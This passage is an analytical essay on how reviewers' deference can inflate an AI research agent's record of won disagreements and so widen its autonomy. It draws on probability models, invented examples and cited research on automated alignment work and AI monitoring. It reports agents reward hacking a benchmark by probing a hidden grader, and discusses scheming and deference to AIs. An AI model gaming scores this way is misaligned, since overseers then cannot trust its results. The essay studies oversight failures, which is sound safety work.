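# How reviewers' deference inflates an AI researcher's record of won disagreements

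## Granting an AI researcher autonomy on its record of won disagreements

An AI research agent is a language model that can write and run code, carry out experiments and report the results, working for hours or days with little human help. Developers already use such agents for alignment research, which is work on making AI systems do what people intend, and many researchers expect the agents to take over a growing share of it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how this might happen. A developer builds agents that can do experimental alignment work and checks that they are not scheming, which means pursuing a hidden objective. Those agents help people gather evidence that the next generation of agents is safe, and each generation does the same for its successor, with people delegating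 more of the work each time. Early on, people choose the research directions and weigh the evidence. Later, the agents propose directions and put together much of the safety assessment, and people end up roughly like a funding body reading the results of a grant.

At each stage, someone has to decide how much research autonomy the agents get, meaning how much they may decide and do without a human's prior approval. A lab may be tempted to base this on the AI's history of disagreements with its reviewers, the humans who oversee its research and can accept or overrule its positions. Suppose the lab logs every case in which the AI and a reviewer hold incompatible positions on a research question or decision. If the reviewer drops their position and the AI's stands, the lab calls this a concession and counts it as a win for the AI. The log is the AI's record, and the share of disagreements it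 has won is its win rate, W.

There is a good case for relying on this record. Where the AI and the reviewer agree, the approval step changes nothing, because the same experiment goes ahead with or without it. Autonomy makes a difference only where the AI would do something that the reviewer would have stopped, and those are the cases in the log. If an AI is right in nine disagreements out of ten, a reviewer who overrules it will usually make the research worse. The disputes also come from real work, on questions where a competent person saw reason to object. (Even an honest log has a gap, since an error that the AI and the reviewer share never becomes a disagreement.)

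But this case needs the AI to have been right, and the log shows only that the reviewer gave way.

### A disputed control condition

In an invented example, an AI agent develops a training method meant to make a language model less deceptive. On a test of deception, the model gave false answers 40% of the time before the training and 25% after it, and the agent credits its method with the 15-point drop. Its control condition, meant to show what would have happened without the method, is the model before this training.

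The reviewer objects that extra training of almost any kind can change how a model answers, so the right control is a copy of the model trained for just as long on unrelated text. The agent replies that earlier papers used the untrained model as their control and that a small pilot found almost no effect from unrelated text. The reply is well organised and cites six papers. The reviewer still has doubts, but the extra run would take two days of computing, eleven other items are waiting for her, and the agent turned out to be right the last few times she objected. She approves the experiment as it stands, and the lab logs the disagreement as a win for the agent.

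Suppose she was right, and training on unrelated text would have brought the rate down to 27%. Then 13 of the 15 points were not due to the method. She made a false concession, meaning she conceded when the AI was wrong, and its log entry looks exactly like that of a deserved win.

At the end of the quarter, the log records 45 wins for the agent in 50 disagreements about experimental design. Because of this 90% win rate, the lab lets the agent choose its control conditions without prior approval. Reviewers now see the controls only after the experiments have run, if they look at them at all, so later mistakes of the same kind are less likely to become disagreements and lower the win rate.

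### The argument, premise by premise

The worry in the example has four premises.

1. An AI that wins more of its recorded disagreements receives more research autonomy.
2. Reviewers sometimes concede when they are right.
3. The lab logs those concessions as wins for the AI.
4. A stronger record brings more such concessions.

It follows that the record and the autonomy can both grow while the AI's reliability stays where it was.

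Premises 2 and 3 make the win rate W too high, because W then reflects how readily reviewers give way as well as how often the AI is right. If the excess were constant, a rise in W would still be a sign of improvement. But under premise 4, reviewers concede more easily to an AI with a good record, so W can rise from one quarter to the next with no change in the AI. Under premise 1, the AI then gains permissions on the basis of the inflated W.

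The conclusion is only that this can happen. A lab whose reviewers concede only when they have checked the AI's reasons and found them sound would log few false concessions. A lab could also reject premise 3 and count a win only after later evidence confirmed the AI's position, which is easy for some research questions and nearly impossible for others.

### How developers extend autonomy in practice

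No AI developer appears to have published a rule that ties an AI's permissions to its win rate against reviewers, so premise 1 has no public support as a description of written policy. Public evidence does show that autonomy is growing quickly through everyday use.

The best figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In September 2026 its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4, called "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the work by August, up from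 less than 1% in February, and AL5 for none of it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages. The index doesn't measure how often Claude was right when a supervisor objected.

A human supervisor can't look at everything either. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and a second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review. About 50 of those reach a person. This monitoring is meant to catch threats, and there is no reason to expect it to catch a badly chosen control condition.

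Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) includes something like a track record. It compares Claude's progress to a career at the company, where employees get more open-ended and important tasks as they gain experience. One of its measures is the success rate of coding sessions. A Claude model judges a session successful if the agent clearly did what the user asked without requiring corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, this rate rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. A user who fails to correct a real mistake can raise the rate, much as a false concession raises W.

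The same publication contains the closest thing to a public record of won disagreements. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the human had the better next step. The best model of November 2025 beat the human 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. On another 127 moments, where the human's move had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. Nobody had to concede, so the exercise avoids the problem in premise 2, but the win rate depended heavily on which disputes were included. Anthropic warns that the first set is not a like-for-like comparison of judgement.

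Staff impressions have also been used as evidence. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It found that a survey of staff who used the model gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions, and partly because people are bad at giving calibrated answers to such surveys. Outside reviewers had much fuller access later that year for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the public still cannot follow their reasoning in detail because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible readings.

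Premise 1 is therefore best read as a claim about habit. People give more autonomy to a colleague who keeps turning out to be right, and they probably do the same with an AI, whether or not anyone keeps a log. This is plausible, but the published figures do not establish it, because the models also became more capable over the same months, and people would have given them some of the extra autonomy under any system.

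### Records that a benchmark scores

Some records never pass through a reviewer. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave a team of nine Claude agents an open problem: how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. They scored each method by the "performance gap recovered",

PGR = (method's score − weak teacher's score) / (ceiling − weak teacher's score),

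where the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and got a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. They had nobody to persuade, because a remote program compared their predictions with answers that they could not see.

A score of this kind can still mislead, because the agents found several ways to raise it without solving the problem (reward hacking). One was to change the answer to a single test question, resubmit, and infer the correct answer from whether the score went up. Wen and colleagues had foreseen none of these tricks, and they concluded that ideas from such agents need testing on entirely new datasets. When they tried one of the leading ideas in Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. Still, a further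 test could expose the inflation in these scores, and a log of concessions has no such test.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a second Anthropic project, which extended the approach to ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods, and a separate evaluator scored the trained models on several benchmarks plus one that the agents never saw. On the hidden benchmark, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers had offered any. Chen and colleagues note that this comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents'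 figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

They chose these tasks partly because an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible human, determines whether a fix works. This is mostly right, though some of the benchmarks use a language model to grade free-form answers. People still have to decide what to measure and what to compare it with. The August study used the untrained model as its baseline, the same control that the reviewer disputes in the invented example. A benchmark score can't settle whether that is the right comparison for a given claim.

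### Research that only people can judge

Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a range from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success, and experts agree on the answers. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria. Some are still easy to judge, such as telling whether a picture shows a bus. Bowkis and colleagues call fuzzy tasks "hard to supervise" when human judgement of them is systematically flawed.

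Alignment research has many tasks of this last sort because researchers cannot observe the thing they care about. Nobody can safely put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Researchers have to use proxies, such as tests of honesty or experiments on smaller models, and judge how much these reveal. They must also combine the results, which is hard because ten reassuring papers provide much less evidence than their number suggests if they all rest on one assumption. Later experiments corrected physicists' belief in the luminiferous aether, but in alignment, the release of a dangerous system may be what exposes an error.

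An extra run would settle part of the dispute over the control condition by measuring how training on unrelated text changes the deception score. It takes judgment to decide whether the text is really unrelated and whether the test captures the kind of deception that matters. If a reviewer wrongly concedes either point, experimental results may never reveal the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues also give reasons to expect reviewers to miss more errors in an AI's research than in a colleague's, which bears directly on premise 2. Developers train these systems on human approval, so the errors that survive are disproportionately those that people fail to notice. Some mistakes will be ones that no human would make and no reviewer thinks to look for; their example is an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals the test to the model being tested. The agents also produce so much work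 that reviewers have to hurry. The paper does not measure how often reviewers miss such errors.

In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is more hopeful about part of the field. He distinguishes three kinds of research: work in which a clear number goes up or down; "normal science", which tests ideas with experiments and mathematics; and conceptual research, in which people can do little but think about the question. He regards much alignment work as normal science, which humans have a good history of evaluating, and wants to automate that part first and use it to improve the methods for checking the rest. If he is right, later experiments could confirm or overturn many recorded wins, and the four-premise argument would apply mainly to conceptual disputes and questions of interpretation.

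Carlsmith's essay also distinguishes between evaluating research by its output, which means reading a paper and checking its claims, and evaluating it by the process behind it, which includes the author's reputation. People rely more on the process as the output becomes harder to check. For an AI, Carlsmith treats this as a problem of generalisation, in which people see how the system does where they can check its answers well, then estimate how it will do where they cannot. When disputes concern hard-to-check questions, each entry in a record of won disagreements is a reviewer's judgement of an output, made where such judgements are weakest. The record looks like evidence about the process, but it is a total of these weak judgements and cannot replace the missing checks.

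### From wider permissions to full deference

In the example the agent gained the right to choose its own controls. The far end of this path is the subject of Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay by Ryan Greenblatt. By deferring to AIs he means having them do virtually all the work of developing their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. (Elsewhere in this discussion "deference" has a narrower sense: adopting a position because of who holds it, and not because of one's own assessment of the reasons.)

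Full deference, in Greenblatt's sense, means that people trust the AIs with everything and no longer have safeguards that would hold if the AIs turned out to be badly misaligned. Both the trust and the loss of safeguards come in degrees. A lab can defer completely on some tasks while keeping control over others, and Greenblatt expects this partial deference to matter well before full deference. The permission to choose control conditions is a small example of partial deference.

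Reviewers also defer most on the work they are least able to check. Redwood Research's requirements include that the AIs be competent and aligned on messy, conceptually confusing tasks with poor feedback. On this view, the first AIs need not be perfect, because if they start out good enough, they can improve the alignment and judgement of their successors. Greenblatt is fairly confident that some such self-correcting process exists but unsure how easy it is to enter. A lab that judged the starting point by a win rate inflated by false concessions could begin the process with AIs that aren't good enough, and human reviewers would then have far fewer chances to notice.

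## What a won disagreement says about who was right

A disagreement between an AI and its reviewer has four possible outcomes, since the AI may be right or wrong and the reviewer may concede or hold. How much the log hides about the AI's side of this depends on three quantities:

- q, the share of disagreements in which the AI is right
- a, the rate at which reviewers concede when it is right
- c, the rate at which they concede when it is wrong

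The AI wins a share qa of all disagreements by being right and a share (1 − q)c through false concessions, so its win rate is

W = qa + (1 − q)c.

A lab can find W from its log but not q, a or c, and many combinations of those three give the same W.

### Two agents with the same record

Two hypothetical AI agents have each had 100 disagreements with reviewers. The first is right 80% of the time, and its reviewers concede 90% of the time when it is right and 15% of the time when it is wrong. The second is right 50% of the time, and its reviewers concede 90% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong.

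| Outcome | Share | 80% agent | 50% agent | Log entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI right, reviewer concedes | qa | 72 | 45 | win |
| AI right, reviewer holds | q(1 − a) | 8 | 5 | loss |
| AI wrong, reviewer concedes | (1 − q)c | 3 | 30 | win |
| AI wrong, reviewer holds | (1 − q)(1 − c) | 17 | 20 | loss |

Both agents have 75 wins and 25 losses. The 80% agent was right in 72 of its 75 wins, or 96%. The 50% agent was right in 45 of its 75 wins, or 60%. A lab that went by win rate would give both the same permissions.

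The 75% record is too low for the better agent, because its reviewers wrongly held out eight times and wrongly conceded only three times. Every false concession raises W, but W exceeds q only when false concessions outnumber the times reviewers wrongly hold out. The 50% agent's reviewers wrongly conceded 30 times and wrongly held out 5 times, which accounts for the 25 points of inflation.

### Reviewers who concede at the same rate either way

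Before anyone knows how a disagreement ended, the odds that the AI is right are q to (1 − q). A win multiplies those odds by a/c. For the 80% agent, a/c is 6, so a win raises the odds from 4 to 1 to 24 to 1. For the 50% agent, a/c is only 1.5, so even odds become 3 to 2.

If a = c, the multiplier is 1 and a win doesn't change the odds. The formula for the win rate then reduces to W = a, which doesn't depend on q. In the dispute over the control condition, the agent had a record of 45 wins in 50 disagreements. If its reviewers conceded 90% of the time regardless of the merits, the agent would have about that record whether it was right 90% of the time or 10% of the time.

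Goldman (2001) proved a more general version of this in *Experts*. He asked how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and in particular whether a second expert's agreement makes a claim more credible. The answer depends on how likely the second expert is to follow the first when the claim is true, compared with when it is false. If the two probabilities are equal, the agreement adds nothing. This is obvious for a guru's disciples, who believe whatever he believes, but it is also true of someone who goes along with the first expert 40% of the time whether the claim is true or false. A reviewer who concedes has come to agree with the AI, and the two probabilities in her case are a and c.

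Goldman also describes what would make the agreement count as evidence. The second person might have reached the conclusion independently, as a reviewer would if she ran the control on unrelated text herself. Or she might listen to the first person's reasons, think of objections the first person had missed, and find that they fail. In both cases she could have caught an error if there had been one.

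Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that the principle behind this argument is not true in general and that Goldman's proof needs an illegitimate assumption. A follower might add information by choosing well whom to follow. If a reviewer studied an AI's early work closely before she began to defer to it, her choice to defer carries information. But she made that choice once, and the log counts every concession that follows from it.

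### Entries that are hard to classify

Premise 3, that the lab logs false concessions as wins, depends on the assumptions that the reviewer either conceded or didn't and that one side was right, but some disagreements don't fit these assumptions.

Suppose the reviewer and the agent settle the control dispute with a compromise, a shorter run on unrelated text at a quarter of the cost. Neither side has conceded, but the lab still has to record an outcome. With 30 wins, 10 losses and 10 compromises, the win rate is 75% if the lab leaves the compromises out, 80% if it counts them as wins and 60% if it counts them as losses. Counting each compromise as half a win would reward an agent for opening with an exaggerated position. It is probably better to split the dispute into separate claims (whether the extra control is necessary, and how long it has to run) and log the outcome of each.

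A reviewer who runs out of time may approve the experiment without having changed her mind. A lab that records only whose position stood would count this as a win for the AI. Such approvals are about equally likely whether the AI is right or wrong, so they raise both a and c. Suppose reviewers of the 80% agent approved for lack of time in 30% of disagreements and judged the rest as before. Its win rate would rise from 75% to 82.5%, while the share of its wins in which it was right would fall from 96% to about 90%. These cases should be logged as unresolved.

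An AI can also be right by luck. The reviewer might concede because of the agent's pilot study, which was far too small to show anything, and a full control run might later find that unrelated text makes no difference. The agent would then count as right under the definition of q. Over a long record, this sort of luck should roughly cancel, because good reasoning sometimes leads to wrong answers too. For the same reason, a false concession need not be anyone's fault. But the luck doesn't cancel if unrelated text hardly ever matters in the agent's experiments so far. An agent that always insists on the control that needs fewer resources would then have a high q without being able to recognise the exceptions, and it would do badly in an area where exceptions are common.

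The hardest case for the premise is a judgement call with two defensible answers. Two competent people might disagree about whether a text on office politics is "unrelated" to deception, and there may be no fact that settles it. If no fact does, q is undefined and a win measures only the AI's influence on the reviewer, but the lab still counts it. If 40% of the 80% agent's disagreements were like this and reviewers conceded nine in ten of them, its win rate would be 81%, and 36 of those 81 points would have no bearing on how often it is right.

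### X-rays without an agreed answer

Nearly half of the questions in a recent experiment on medical images had no agreed answer. In the experiment, reported in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 Hungarian high-school students without medical training judged whether each of 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. Each student did this once alone and once with an AI classifier, in random order, 28 days apart. In the AI session, students gave a first answer, then saw the classifier's answer, a confidence score and a heatmap, and then gave a final answer.

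The X-rays and their labels came from a public repository. The classifier had been trained on other images from that repository. The researchers picked the 50 X-rays so that the classifier would match the labels on exactly 35, because they wanted an assistant that was credible but often wrong.

Judged by the repository's labels, students were right 60.4% of the time alone and 65.3% with the classifier, a statistically significant gain. The researchers also had a radiologist and two radiology residents regrade the X-rays without seeing the labels or the answers from the classifier and the students. This panel graded 23 of the 50 X-rays as doubtful, between healthy and diseased. On the 27 clear X-rays, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant in the main analysis, though a secondary test found a small effect. The gain on all 50 X-rays was also not significant, whether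 the researchers counted all the doubtful ones as healthy or all of them as diseased.

The students' changes of answer are the closest thing in the study to concessions, although a few of them may have been moves away from the classifier. Whether a change counts as an improvement depends on the standard and on which X-rays it covers:

| X-rays and standard | Changes for the better | Changes for the worse | Share for the better |
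| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 50, repository labels | 184 | 59 | 76% |
| 27 clear ones, repository labels | 68 | 33 | 67% |
| 27 clear ones, panel's grades | 61 | 40 | 60% |
| 23 doubtful ones, repository labels | 116 | 26 | 82% |

Of the 184 apparent improvements, 116 were on X-rays that the panel could not call healthy or diseased. Baltay and colleagues conclude that the classifier steered students toward the repository's label on these X-rays. An AI that tends to answer the way the answer key does will look most helpful on the questions where the key is hardest to defend.

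The panel's grades are not necessarily closer to the truth than the repository's. The three panel members agreed only slightly on exact grades, and their grades were higher on average than the repository's, so the two groups of experts may have used different cutoffs. The students were teenagers, and clinicians might have reacted differently to the classifier. Still, the study shows that the same people, images and AI answers support different conclusions about how much the AI helped, depending on which experts' grades are used as the standard.

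The repository's labels were older than the experiment, so the classifier could not have influenced them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) describes a case in which AI help did change the standard. The researchers showed crowdworkers a language model's suggestions on subjective labelling tasks with several plausible answers. The suggestions did not make the workers faster, but they made them more confident, and the workers adopted so many that the distribution of labels changed significantly. When the researchers used these labels as the answer key for testing language models, the models' scores went up. A lab could make the same mistake if it settled old disagreements by asking people who had since picked up the AI's conventions.

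### Deferring to a party with a good record

A reviewer who concedes to an AI with a good record may be acting sensibly, even when the concession turns out to be false. If the AI was right in 95% of past disagreements, she is probably wrong in this one, and it would be odd for her to ignore that. On this view, the reviewers in the invented example are learning from experience and have nothing to correct.

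The philosophical version of this objection is the preemption view of authority, which Joseph Raz developed for politics and Linda Zagzebski extended to belief in a 2012 book. Zagzebski summarises it in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014). If I judge, as carefully as I can, that I am more likely to get the truth by believing what someone else believes than by working it out myself, then the fact that they believe something should replace my other reasons on the matter, not just be added to them. I still have the old reasons, but they no longer count, just as a driver at a red light knows she is in a hurry but gives that no weight. A reviewer who treated the AI as an authority would likewise remember her worry about the control condition and give it no weight.

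The main support for preemption is the track-record argument, which Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, quotes from Raz and then criticises. The argument is that if I give the authority's opinion extra weight but still overrule it when my own reasons seem strong enough, I make mistakes at the authority's rate when I follow it and at my own, higher rate when I overrule it. I can therefore do as well as the authority only by following it every time. Zagzebski adds an experiment with a light that flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats always bet on green and are right 75% of the time. People bet on green only about 75% of the time, so they are right about 62.5% of the time.

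The argument works well with some numbers. For example, if an AI is right in 95% of disagreements, and reviewers concede 90% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong, the final decision is correct in 87.5% of cases. If reviewers always conceded, it would be correct in 95%.

The argument fails with other numbers. When the agent is right in 80 out of 100 disagreements, its reviewers reach the correct decision in 89, by conceding rightly in 72 and holding rightly in 17. If they conceded every time, they would be correct in only 80. They are right in 17 of the 25 cases where they hold, so they do better than the agent when they overrule it. Raz assumes that no other relevant information is available, but these reviewers evidently have some.

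Lackey argues more generally that someone who follows an authority except when its claim is highly doubtful will do better than someone who always follows it. Even if always following it were best, nobody would have to set their own reasons aside. They could reach the same beliefs by treating the authority's opinion as strong enough to outweigh everything else. Zagzebski allows that an authority can lose its standing by making an outrageous claim, as when a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. Lackey replies that the patient can see this is outrageous only by weighing it against what she already knows, which preemption was supposed to rule out. Lackey would treat experts as advisers, much as jurors weigh an expert witness's testimony along with the rest of the evidence.

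Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, adds that authorities are not omniscient. He retells the story of a trainee pilot who calculated that he should cross a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without explaining. The trainee obeyed, although he may well have had good reasons that the instructor had not considered. Jäger also thinks that preemption hinders understanding, because a good teacher helps pupils see where their own reasons go wrong instead of asking them to drop those reasons. Moderate critics like him accept that preemption can be appropriate for someone who knows nothing about the subject and knows that the authority is highly reliable, but a research reviewer seldom knows so little.

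*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies the debate to machines and proposes a compromise. Users should normally defer to an AI system that is reliably better than they are, but they should withhold or revisit their deference if the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or the user has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider. In the control dispute, whether the last condition applies depends on what the reviewer doubts. The agent had already answered the general worry about unrelated text with its pilot. But if she thinks the pilot was too small, and the agent's reply never addressed the pilot's size, she has grounds to maintain her objection.

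The critics seem right about reviewers who can tell the AI's good positions from its bad ones, and Raz seems right about reviewers whose objections are mostly noise. Either way, the objection shows that conceding because of the AI's record is not always a mistake. But it depends on the record being sound. If a reviewer defers because the AI was reportedly right 95% of the time, and the lab got that figure by counting concessions, she knows only that earlier reviewers conceded.

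Goldman considers past track records perhaps the best evidence a layperson can have about an expert, and explains how to check one. In 2001 hardly anyone could judge a prediction that Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on a certain day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to. An expert who repeatedly makes predictions that later become easy to check builds a record that doesn't depend on whether anyone believed the predictions at the time.

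### What a copied verdict adds to the record

A reviewer who always concedes has a = c = 1. With the AI that is right in 95% of disagreements, this policy gave better decisions than her own judgement did. It also gives the AI a win rate of 100%, which wouldn't change if the next version were right only 70% of the time. Her concessions are therefore no evidence of how often the AI is right, even when conceding is the correct decision.

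Economists have studied the same effect in groups. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, imagine people deciding one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be worth having or not. Each person gets a private clue that is correct with probability p, and sees what everyone before them did but not the clues they had. (Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model of herd behaviour in the same year.)

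The first person follows their own clue. If they adopt and the second person's clue is also favourable, the second adopts too. If the second person's clue is unfavourable, the evidence is balanced and they toss a coin. If both adopt, the third person should adopt even with an unfavourable clue, because the two adoptions outweigh it. The fourth person knows this, so they learn nothing from the third adoption and are in the same position as the third person. The result is an informational cascade, in which everyone from then on adopts and no one's private clue becomes visible to the others.

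Everyone in the model reasons correctly, but the group can still settle on the wrong answer. If each clue is correct 70% of the time, the paper's formulas give about a 25% chance that the group ends up in the wrong cascade, however many people join it. If its members could see one another's clues, a large group would almost certainly get the answer right. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a later survey of such models, lists inaccurate decisions and poor pooling of information among their typical results.

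Reviewers who consult an AI's record are in a similar situation, except that people in the model all answer one question, while reviewers judge separate disputes and share the question of whether the AI is reliable. A reviewer who doubts an experiment but concedes because of the AI's 90% win rate has let the earlier verdicts outweigh her own clue, and the next reviewer sees one more win. If the first reviewer had written down her own assessment before looking at the record, that information would have survived even if she then conceded.

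The record may therefore justify her concession, but her concession can't also count as new support for the record. Suppose independent tests show that an AI was right in 19 of its first 20 disagreements, and that reviewers conceded in exactly those 19. Because of that record, they concede the next 80 without examining them. The log now has 99 wins in 100 disagreements. If the lab treats all 100 as separate checks, the usual 95% confidence interval for q runs from about 95% to almost 100%. But only the first 20 were checks, and for 19 out of 20 the interval starts at about 75%. Each of the 80 concessions may have been reasonable, but the evidence is still compatible with an AI that is wrong in a fifth of its disagreements. The 99% record may also make the next reviewers even more willing to concede.

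## How a strong record brings further concessions

Premise 4 is that reviewers who are right concede more often to an AI with a stronger record. A small model shows how much this could inflate the record.

Suppose that a lab works out an agent's win rate at the end of each round, say a quarter, and that its reviewers know the result. The agent is right in half of its disagreements (q = 0.5), and reviewers concede 90% of the time when it is right (a = 0.9). These two numbers never change. In round one the agent has no record yet, and reviewers concede 20% of the time when it is wrong (c = 0.2). In every later round,

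c = 0.2 + 0.5 × (W in the previous round).

The 0.5 is an invented figure. It means that each 10-point rise in the win rate leads reviewers to concede 5 more of every 100 disagreements in which the agent is wrong. With q and a fixed, the win rate is W = 0.45 + 0.5c.

| Round | c | W | Wins in which the agent was right | Disagreements with the correct outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 82% | 85% |
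| 2 | 48% | 69% | 65% | 71% |
| 3 | 54% | 72% | 62% | 68% |
| 4 | 56% | 73% | 62% | 67% |
| Much later | 57% | 73% | 61% | 67% |

The 55% win rate from round one adds 27.5 points in round two to c, the rate at which reviewers concede when the agent is wrong. The agent is wrong in half of its disagreements, so its win rate, W, rises by about 14 points. Those 14 points then raise c by another 7 and W by another 3.5. Each rise in W is a quarter of the one before, so W levels off at about 73%.

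If the lab extends the agent's autonomy once its win rate reaches 70%, the agent qualifies in round three. It is no more reliable than it was in round one, when its win rate was 15 points too low. Over the same period, the share of disagreements that the reviewers resolve correctly falls from 85% to 67%.

A lab could slow this down by judging the agent on its whole log instead of the latest round. With rounds of equal size, the agent would then reach 70% in round eleven, but the overall win rate would still rise slowly towards 73%.

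### What makes the rise larger or smaller

Let s be the strength of the reviewers' response to the record, which is 0.5 in the example. Once the win rate has settled, it is the same in one round as in the next, and solving for it gives

settled W = (W in round one) / (1 − (1 − q)s).

The increase in the win rate depends on (1 − q)s, the share of disagreements in which the AI is wrong multiplied by how strongly reviewers respond to its record. In the example this is 0.25, so the win rate settles a third above its initial value. If reviewers ignored the record, s would be 0 and W would stay at 55%. As long as s is below 1, the win rate settles below 100%.

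The effect is larger for worse agents because they have more disagreements in which a false concession is possible. The next table repeats the example with only q changed.

| Agent is right in | W in round one | Settled W | Wins in which it was right, round one | The same, once W has settled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% of disagreements | 34% | 57% | 53% | 32% |
| 50% | 55% | 73% | 82% | 61% |
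| 80% | 76% | 84% | 95% | 85% |

The worst agent gains 23 points and the best gains 8. The agents stay in the correct order, but the gap between the best and worst shrinks from 42 points to 28, so good agents are harder to tell from bad ones by their records.

Labs replace their models every few months, often under the same name, so a new model can also benefit from a reputation its predecessor earned. Suppose the new version of the 50% agent is right only 30% of the time, but reviewers treat it as they treated the old one. It will win 67% of its disagreements in its first round, compared with 41% if the reviewers had never seen a record. A lab might attribute the drop from the old version's 73% to chance.

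The model leaves out the effect of a good record on reviewers when the agent is right. A good record would presumably make them concede more readily in those cases too, which would raise W further by adding deserved wins. The model also assumes that reviewers never find out which of their concessions were mistakes. Reviewers who do find out have a reason to trust the record less, so s should be smaller for them.

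### Objections that reviewers stop raising

A reviewer can also concede without ever voicing an objection. She might notice that a control condition looks weak but say nothing because she remembers losing her last few disagreements with the AI, so it looks to the lab as if everyone agreed with the decision.

If reviewers think the 50% agent is wrong in 100 cases and raise all 100 objections, with no record to influence them, the agent wins 55, as in round one, and 10 of those wins are false concessions. If the reviewers instead keep 40 of these objections to themselves, 20 sound and 20 mistaken, and handle the rest as before, the log has 33 wins in 60 disagreements, so W is still 55%. But 26 of the agent's errors get through instead of 10, because the reviewers wrongly concede 6 and never mention the other 20.

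W stays the same here only because the reviewers withhold sound and mistaken objections in equal numbers. Suppose they instead withhold 20 sound objections that they would not have conceded. This removes 20 losses from the log and leaves the agent with 55 wins in 80 disagreements, or 69%. That is the same as in round two of the model, but with no extra false concessions. Withholding objections can also lower W, if reviewers mostly withhold those they would have conceded anyway.

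In each case the number of disagreements falls. It would also fall if the agent were getting better, so a lab can't tell from the count alone whether the agent has become more reliable or reviewers are objecting less.

Research on grants offers some evidence that people who lose a close contest try less often afterwards. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) uses data from a large academic funding programme to study why scientists with similar abilities often end up with very different careers. The sociologist Robert Merton took the term "Matthew effect" from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew to describe how well-known scientists tend to get more than their share of credit, and unknown ones less. To separate early success from ability, the study compares applicants who had just won an early-career award with applicants who had just missed it, because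 people so close to the line should be about equally good.

Scholars who narrowly missed the award won half as much grant money over the next eight years as those who narrowly won it. According to The Scientist's *Study*, this was partly because the near-losers were less likely to apply for other funding. Bol described them as talented but unlucky young scholars.

The parallel with grants is loose, because a reviewer who loses an argument has much less at stake than a scientist who loses a grant. A grant also pays for time and equipment, which may improve the winner's later work, while a false concession doesn't improve an AI's research. But in both cases, a gap between two records can grow because the losing side stops competing. A lab that looks only at how reviewers decide the disputes that do arise would miss this.

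### The halo effect

In the cases described so far, reviewers had doubts and suppressed them. A strong record might also prevent doubts from forming. Psychologists use the term "halo effect" for the way a good overall impression of someone raises the ratings of their individual qualities.

Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920, in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*. He noticed that when army officers rated their men on separate qualities, such as physique, intelligence and leadership, the ratings agreed more closely than he thought plausible. The officers seemed to be marking each quality up or down to fit a general opinion of the man.

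In a 1977 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed students one of two filmed interviews with the same college teacher, who acted warmly in one and coldly in the other. Students who saw the warm interview tended to find his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold one tended to find them irritating. The students didn't realise that how much they liked him had affected these ratings.

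In the control dispute, a reviewer influenced by the halo effect would find the agent's pilot study more convincing and its six citations more relevant than if they had come from a new colleague. She would concede and honestly report that she had checked the reasons and found them good, so asking reviewers whether they conceded on the merits would miss these cases.

### One manuscript under two names

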